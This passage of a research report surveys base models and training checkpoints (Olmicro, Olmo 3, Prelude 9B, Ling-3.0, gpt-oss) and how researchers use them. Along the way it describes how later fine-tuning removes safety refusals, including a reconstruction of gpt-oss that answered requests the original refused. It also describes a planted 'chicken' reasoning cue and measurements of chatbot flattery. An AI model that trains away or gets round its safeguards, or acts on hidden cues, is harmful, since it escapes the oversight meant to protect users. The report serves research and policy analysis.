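The two models learned the arithmetic equally well, so the difference cannot come from one of them learning more. The order of the text also mattered. When the team trained models on both filtered web text and safety text, refusals fell by an average of 21 points if the safety text came last and 36 points if it came first. Copying refusal phrases probably does not explain the protection, because another copy of the model had trained on text about rules and values for AI, which contained more of those phrases, and gained no consistent protection.

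The protected model was not clearly safer, because it also refused more harmless requests and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the answers were. The protection also shrank when the team started from later checkpoints, from 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens to 3.0 at 504 billion and 0.5 at 4 trillion. By then, 500 million tokens were only about 0.01% of the model's training data. Real mid-training is proportionally much larger. Olmo 3's, for example, was nearly 2% of its pre-training, above the 1% that gave the strongest effect here. Lu and colleagues did not test a final stage of that size on a fully trained model.

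### Leaving knowledge out

Later training can weaken a model's tendency to refuse, so some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the pre-training data and trained 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. They found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text meant to restore the missing knowledge. That is more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after pre-training could withstand. This is strong evidence that missing knowledge is harder to restore than a refusal is to remove, at least in models of this size. Someone with more data and computing power could still train them further than these tests did.

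When O'Brien and colleagues put the filtered-out material in the prompt, as a search tool might, models trained without it could still use it. A developer who relies on filtering therefore also needs to control what the model can look up.

### Choosing a checkpoint to adapt

Someone choosing between checkpoints should run a short version of the planned fine-tuning on each, tuning the learning rate separately, and then test the results on the new task and on any abilities the model has to keep. If preference training or reinforcement learning will follow, the trial should include some of that too, since Lu and colleagues' models looked alike until that stage.

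The finished base model is usually the safer choice for a team without the budget for trials. Yano and colleagues found an advantage for a constant learning rate, but they compared models trained on the same data. A published checkpoint from before annealing usually hasn't been trained on the last part of the data either. Trinity Large's TrueBase, for example, wasn't trained on the text richest in mathematics and code. The learning rate's advantage of about a point is unlikely to make up for that.

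An earlier checkpoint makes more sense for a team with enough data to do its own mid-training. Such a team needs a fairly high learning rate, and raising the rate after annealing can damage the model. When Singhal and colleagues mid-trained Lightning at the highest of three rates, its MATH-500 score fell from 79.7% to 61.7%. At the lowest rate, the score fell by less than a point, but in early runs that rate had led to smaller gains after fine-tuning.

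The learning rate used in fine-tuning can matter as much as the checkpoint. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with a billion weights at different rates and compared them at the same training loss. The models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general ability. The researchers recommend the lowest rate that still gives good results on the new task. Finding that rate requires testing on examples not used in training, because a model with a low training loss may still answer new requests badly.

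## Why do researchers need base checkpoints, and which can they get?

Researchers need base and intermediate checkpoints to find out when a model acquired a behaviour and what caused it. For some models with up to tens of billions of weights, they can get both the training data and checkpoints from throughout training. For some much larger models, they can get only the base weights. For the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, they can get none of these.

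### Experiments that need earlier checkpoints

Suppose a researcher wants to know which stage of training made a chatbot flatter its users. The researcher can give the same prompts to the base model and to the checkpoints saved after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. If the four models flattered the user in, say, 5%, 8%, 30% and 31% of their answers, preference training would be the likely cause. Without the base model, the researcher couldn't tell whether the 8% came from fine-tuning or pre-training. *Answering in the User's Variety* compares checkpoints in this way for four sizes of OLMo 2 and two of Olmo 3, and identifies the exact version of each so that others can use the same weights.

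The checkpoints also have to come from the same line of training. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) studies 56 checkpoints from three families of models that use only some of their weights for each token. In one family, OLMoE, the 34 pre-training checkpoints come from the 0924 release, while the base and post-trained models come from the 0125 release. A difference between the two groups may therefore come from the change of release rather than the stage of training.

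Researchers can see when an ability appears by running the same test on many checkpoints from one training run. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 checkpoints from one Pythia run, including 11 from the first 512 steps, when a model changes fastest. It also uses 42 Olmo 3 checkpoints from pre-training, mid-training and the long-document stage. Researchers can use these checkpoints to check whether an ability grew steadily or appeared when the training data changed, since the finished model might score the same in both cases.

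Another use is predicting which passages a model will memorise. A model has memorised a passage if it reproduces the rest word for word when given the beginning. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Biderman and colleagues tested whether a developer could use an early checkpoint as a warning and stop a run before the model memorised private text. They treated whatever the checkpoint had already memorised as a prediction about the finished model, and measured

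$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{predicted and memorised}}{\text{predicted}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{predicted and memorised}}{\text{memorised}}$$

Suppose the finished model memorises 1,000 passages, and an early checkpoint has memorised 200, of which 190 are among the 1,000. Precision is 95%, but recall is 19%, so the developer would get no warning about 810 passages. In the real results, precision was high throughout, but recall became high only late in training, after most of the money was spent. A checkpoint from about a sixth of the way through the largest Pythia model's training predicted that model's final memorisation less well than a finished model about half the size did. Biderman and colleagues called the results largely negative.

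Predicting which passages a model will memorise is still an open problem for pre-training. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) lists it among the questions that a science of training should answer, and notes that repetition and recency don't fully explain what a model memorises. For fine-tuning, *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports successful predictions from only the starting model and the new dataset. Removing the passages most at risk greatly reduced memorisation and barely affected the model's usefulness. Fine-tuning is easier because the prediction can use a model that is already trained.

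Researchers can also resume pre-training from a checkpoint on edited text to test whether some feature of the text causes a behaviour. For example, they could take a checkpoint from three quarters of the way through pre-training and continue it twice, once on the original remaining text and once with "he" and "she" swapped. If only the model trained on the swapped text loses a gender stereotype, the pronouns in the last quarter of the original text helped to maintain it. Wang and colleagues used this kind of design when they made the word "chicken" a cue for reasoning.

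To reproduce a training run closely from a checkpoint, researchers need the optimiser state as well as the weights. This state usually includes running averages of recent gradients, which the training program uses to set the next step for each weight. Without it, the first steps after a restart will differ from the original run. Even with every file, a repeated run will not be identical. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) warns of this on *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, the page for extra early checkpoints it made by rerunning part of the training. Researchers should therefore also repeat the unedited run to see how much two runs differ by chance.

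Tracing an output to its source requires the training text. One method asks how much a training step on document $d$ would help the model with a test question $z$. If $L_d$ and $L_z$ are the losses on the two, a small step on the document changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla L_d$, and the loss on the question becomes approximately

$$L_z(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_z \cdot \nabla L_d$$

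The product of the two gradients therefore estimates the document's influence. If the gradients point in similar directions, training the model on the document also helps it with the question.

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Riedl and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate version of this method to study which parts of Olmo 3 7B's pre-training text support reasoning about people. Scores for single documents were too noisy, so they added them up within 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. Social and scientific reasoning drew on clearly different parts of the text. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, writing with much dialogue and personal interaction had an outsized influence on social reasoning.

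The team then made the model unlearn some of the text. Unlearning influential topics, such as literature, lowered the social reasoning score more than unlearning a random selection of text did. This is better evidence than the influence scores alone, but removing knowledge from a trained model is not the same as never teaching it. To confirm the result, the team would have to retrain the model without that text.

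Each design needs different files:

| Study | Files it needs |
|---|---|
| Attributing a trait to a stage | The base model and a checkpoint after each later stage |
| Watching an ability appear | Many checkpoints from one run |
| Predicting memorisation in pre-training | Early checkpoints and the training text |
| Restarting with edited data | A checkpoint, its optimiser state, the remaining text and the training code |
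| Tracing an output to its source | The weights and the training text |

### Pythia and Olmicro

Many of these experiments began with Pythia, a suite of models that the non-profit research group EleutherAI released in 2023. The models have the same architecture and were trained on their data in the same order, so any two differ mainly in size, and researchers can compare them at the same point in training. *Pythia* (2023) demonstrates the suite with studies of gender bias, memorisation and how a term's frequency in the training text affects what a model learns.

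Pythia is now a poor stand-in for current models, for reasons given in *Olmicro* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of an Ai2 technical report. Even the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion weights, solves under 5% of GSM8K's grade-school math problems. The models can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and they were trained in a single stage, so they can't be used to study mid-training.

Newer small models are much better, but most come without intermediate checkpoints or training data. The small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models also learned partly from larger teacher models, so a difference between two sizes may come from the teacher rather than the size. Most of the strong models with open data have at least 7 billion weights, which makes them expensive to retrain.

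Ai2 released Olmicro on November 30, 2026 to fill this gap. Like Pythia, it uses one recipe for several model sizes and includes checkpoints from during training, but it has a current architecture and three stages of training. The release contains five models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Each model trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight, then on 100 billion tokens of mid-training data and another 100 billion that included long documents.

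| Model | Pre-training tokens | Estimated training time on one eight-GPU machine |
|---|---|---|
| 275M | 423 billion | 1 day |
| 450M | 754 billion | 2.8 days |
| 810M | 1.42 trillion | 8.8 days |
| 1.4B | 2.59 trillion | 28 days |
| 2.7B | 5.07 trillion | 103 days |

A university group could afford to retrain the smallest model many times. Ai2 also provides the full training state on its *Olmicro* page on Hugging Face, including what researchers need to restart training exactly. The learning rate falls to zero at the end of each stage, and the next stage starts with a new optimiser. Park notes that this lets researchers start their own mid-training from any pre-training checkpoint.

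Ai2 fitted a trend line to the benchmark scores of the four smaller models and used it to predict the largest model's average score of 56.5 to within 0.3 points. Researchers may therefore be able to test a change on the smaller models and predict its effect on the largest. But the largest model took less than four times as much computing as the next one down, so the trend may not hold for much larger models. Single abilities may also be harder to predict, because they tend to change less smoothly than an average over many tests.

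Pythia is better than Olmicro for comparing finished models of different sizes. Pythia's models all trained on the same number of tokens, while Olmicro's larger models trained on more, so comparing two finished Olmicro models mixes the effect of size with that of extra data. Ai2 also saved most Olmicro checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, which is too coarse for studying the first few hundred steps. It reported good results from post-training, including 77.3% on MATH-500 for the largest model, but according to Park the release includes neither the post-trained models nor the code that produced them. So researchers who want to attribute a trait to a stage of post-training need another suite.

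### Olmo 3, Prelude 9B and Ling-3.0

Olmo 3 is the best choice for following a trait through post-training, because Ettinger and colleagues released checkpoints and data from every stage. In *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, Wolfe writes that people could use these files to retrain the models from scratch. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues at Google (2026) have since repeated the pre-training and mid-training of the smaller model with different software and chips, and their model matched the original on text held out from training (*Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*).

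That is strong evidence that nothing essential to those two stages is missing, although Ai2 staff co-wrote the Google post. The team did not repeat the post-training. For research, Olmo 3 mainly lacks small sizes and a base model trained without assistant-like text, since its mid-training data contain reasoning written by other AI models.

In December 2026, OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium, released a base model with 9 billion weights, trained on about 10 trillion tokens. About 80% of the training text is English, mathematics and code, and the rest is in other, mostly European languages. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* announcement lists checkpoints from before and after annealing, intermediate checkpoints, code, settings, logs and test results. According to the OpenEuroLLM project page, checkpoints are 2,400 steps apart, or about 20 billion tokens.

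The consortium has published the pre-annealing data but is still preparing the annealing data, so outside researchers can't yet check how the training text of the two main checkpoints differs. The instruction-tuned version is also due later. OpenEuroLLM says Prelude has no refusal behaviour because it has had no safety training. That claim needs testing, because other base models have refused some requests and Prelude's knowledge cutoff is the end of 2025, when the web already contained a lot of chatbot text.

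Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, released base versions of two Ling-3.0 models, with 7.9 billion and 124 billion weights, on August 20, 2026. According to *开发者要基座模型，蚂蚁真给了！6大训练关键节点同步开源* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, a developer had asked for a base model on the smaller model's Hugging Face page because it would be easier to adapt than a post-trained one. For each model, Ant released a checkpoint from after pre-training, another from after mid-training, and a final base made by merging.

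Merging takes the place of annealing. The team keeps the learning rate constant, saves several checkpoints and averages their weights. If $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are the changes made between successive checkpoints, the equal average of the next three checkpoints is

$$\frac{\theta_1 + \theta_2 + \theta_3}{3} = \theta_0 + u_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}u_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}u_3$$

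Merging checkpoints makes later changes count for less, much as if the learning rate had fallen. A developer can try out different learning-rate decays by changing the weightings, without retraining. Outsiders can do little of this with Ling-3.0, because Ant published only one checkpoint per model from the end of mid-training. But they can compare the same model before and after merging, without a change in data affecting the result.

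| | Olmicro | Olmo 3 | Prelude 9B | Ling-3.0 base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 7 and 32 billion | 9 billion | 7.9 and 124 billion |
| Earlier checkpoints | 1,707 | From every stage | Saved about every 20 billion tokens | Two per model |
| Pre-training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Mid-training or annealing data | Yes | Yes | Pending | Not listed |
| Training code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
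| Post-trained version | No | Yes, with each stage | Pending | Yes |

Ling-3.0 is therefore useful for fine-tuning and comparing training stages, but not for tracing an output to its source. The same is true of Trinity Large and its TrueBase checkpoint.

### How published research uses open weights

Most published work with open models adapts them instead of studying how they were trained. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, examined papers from 2019 to 2024 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They reviewed about 550 papers on eight families of open models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and found 258 uses of a model that required its weights, in 242 different papers. The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several things:

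| Use | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% |
| Making the model smaller or cheaper to run | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Continued pre-training | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

For comparison, they looked at 137 uses of closed models. In all 129 uses of GPT-4 or Claude 3, researchers only prompted the model. The other eight uses involved fine-tuning GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's online service, which accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data. The service showed researchers the loss and accuracy during training but did not let them inspect the model or use their own training methods.

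This is good evidence that researchers do more kinds of work when they have the weights. It is weaker evidence about base models, because Miller and colleagues did not record whether each paper used a base or a chat version. They also left out papers that only prompted an open model, so the table does not give shares of all research on open models. None of the eight families has public pre-training data, so the sample could include few, if any, studies that trace outputs to their sources. Miller and colleagues suggest studying models such as BLOOM and OLMo to learn what open data adds.

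### Which base models are missing?

Closed laboratories use their own base models in research but do not publish them. OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration before post-training, and Marks and colleagues compared the base and finished versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their coin experiment. Both papers rely on the base model as their control, so outsiders without access to it cannot repeat either test or try a different prompt.

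Companies that publish weights vary. The European Open Source AI Index, last updated in August 2026, lists the base model behind each system, although a listed name does not guarantee that anyone can download it:

| System | Base model listed |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral-Large-3-675B-Base-2512 |
| Google's Gemma | Gemma-3-27B-PT |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E |
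| Alibaba's Qwen | Unspecified |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Unspecified |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | Unspecified |

Mistral's entry lists a separate base for a model with 675 billion weights, which suggests that size alone need not stop a company from naming one. A family marked "unspecified" may still have public base models. Binz and colleagues tested base versions of Qwen3.5, for instance. But when Alibaba released Qwen3 in 2025, it published base versions of the smaller models and not of the largest, which has 235 billion weights. DeepSeek seems to have kept publishing base weights after the version in the index, because Nutter and colleagues needed those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash for their grafting experiment.

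The index lists no series of intermediate checkpoints for any of these seven companies. For most of their models, researchers can at best compare the checkpoint from the end of pre-training or mid-training with the finished assistant.

### The attempt to recover a base from gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 as its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but only in post-trained form. Within two weeks, according to VentureBeat (2025), Cornell Tech doctoral student Jack Morris had trained the smaller model a little further so that it continued ordinary text again, and had published the result. The new model wrote more varied text and answered requests that the original refused.

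Morris said that he had recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", but not its weights, a difference that matters for research. Suppose post-training moved one weight from 2 to 5, and the further training moved it to 4.6, where the output looks like ordinary web text again. The published file doesn't record that the weight was once 2. With billions of weights, very many settings produce similar text, and the further training stops at one near where it started instead of returning to the original.

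The model also kept traces of post-training, and sometimes still behaved like a polite chatbot when given a prompt laid out as a conversation. A researcher who compared it with gpt-oss could not tell whether a shared habit came from pre-training or from post-training that Morris's training had not removed. A difference between the two might come from OpenAI's post-training or from Morris's training. Without the real base model, nobody outside OpenAI can measure the size of the error. The reconstruction is useful for seeing what the released weights can still produce, but not as a control.

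### Should developers withhold base models?

A base model has had no safety training, so it may help with a dangerous request that its post-trained version would refuse. Ant warns developers not to offer its base models directly to the public as chatbots, and not to use them where safety is critical without more training and testing. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) discusses this loss of control for downloadable models in general.

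Withholding the base model adds little protection if the post-trained weights are already public, as with gpt-oss. Someone can train the refusals away, and Morris's work suggests that this takes little effort. Withholding protects more when a company's models run only on its own servers, because publishing the base would put most of a frontier model's knowledge beyond the company's control for the first time. O'Brien and colleagues' approach of filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data could make a release safer, since it does not rely on refusals.

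Copyright is another concern. Morris's version of gpt-oss reproduced three of the six book excerpts he tried, according to VentureBeat. Six is too few to estimate how much text the model has memorised, but publishing a model that reproduces books could expose its developer to lawsuits. But the excerpts were probably already stored in the weights that OpenAI published, and post-training had only made them harder to extract. Outside researchers are more likely to find such problems if they can test the base model and search its training data.

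Publishing a base model could also help competitors. Because pre-training takes most of the computing, a rival that starts from a published base avoids most of the cost. Intermediate checkpoints would give it information about how the developer trained the model. Miller and colleagues name intellectual property, competition and revenue as reasons companies limit even the access they sell. This is a strong commercial argument for keeping the newest base private, but it is much weaker for a model the company has already replaced, so companies could publish their bases after a delay.

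Ai2 argues that openness has exposed problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden, including gaps in its models' medical knowledge. It also describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced unwanted behaviour to individual preference-training examples and then tested fixes. Ai2 has an interest in promoting its own approach, but Goodfire could not have done this work without the training data. Releasing a much more capable model would still carry risks. Withholding it would reduce those risks but also hinder safety work.

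### Access without full release

A company could let researchers send text to a base model and receive next-token probabilities, without giving them the weights. That would be enough to repeat the calibration and coin experiments, or to see whether a trait was present before post-training. If the company also offered a checkpoint from each later stage, researchers could work out when the trait appeared. The company could still monitor requests and block dangerous ones, but the results would be reliable only if it disclosed its filters or switched them off.

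Other designs need more help from the developer. A researcher who wants to trace an output could submit a method for the company to run on its private data, and get back totals for each topic instead of the text. The company would have to run and pay for any experiment that tests an edit to the training data. Miller and colleagues note that companies could offer much deeper access than they do, but that each extension risks exposing more of their intellectual property.

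This kind of access would help even with some public models. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between releasing a model and making it usable, and estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware requires at least $200,000 of GPUs, even at reduced precision. A small university group may therefore get more from a hosted base model than from weights it cannot run. However, the company can change or withdraw a hosted model, and then nobody can repeat the experiments that used it. A company that offers such access should keep each version available for a stated period and tell researchers exactly which checkpoint they are using.

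### From small open models to frontier ones

Average benchmark scores can change smoothly with model size, as Olmicro's did, but particular behaviours are less predictable. Biderman and colleagues found that small models were poor predictors of which passages a larger one would memorise. Springer and colleagues found that, at the amounts of training they tested, too much pre-training harmed fine-tuning in a model with a billion weights but not in models seven times as large. Lu and colleagues found that the effect of a final portion of safety text on refusals nearly disappeared when they started from later checkpoints of the same model.

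The largest public base models are closer to frontier models in size, but not in data or post-training. Frontier companies do far more reinforcement learning than the teams behind open models, and much of the behavior users see may come from it. Architecture also differs. In Olmicro, four of every five layers keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at each earlier token. Some Qwen models also mix these two kinds of layer, according to Park, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their designs. Findings about individual components are therefore less likely to carry over to frontier models than findings about the effect of training data.

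Experiments on small models are most convincing as evidence that something can happen. There is no obvious reason why a larger network could not learn a cue like the one in the "chicken" experiment, but the experiment cannot show how strongly a frontier model depends on such cues. An effect that appears in several model families, and stays the same size or grows as models get larger, is a much better guide to frontier models than one measured in a single small model.

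Companies can test the most important findings on their own base models. OpenAI did this with the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* and found that their effects mostly did not carry over to realistic tests. The original team could not have learned this from its own models, and other researchers cannot check it without access to OpenAI's checkpoints.
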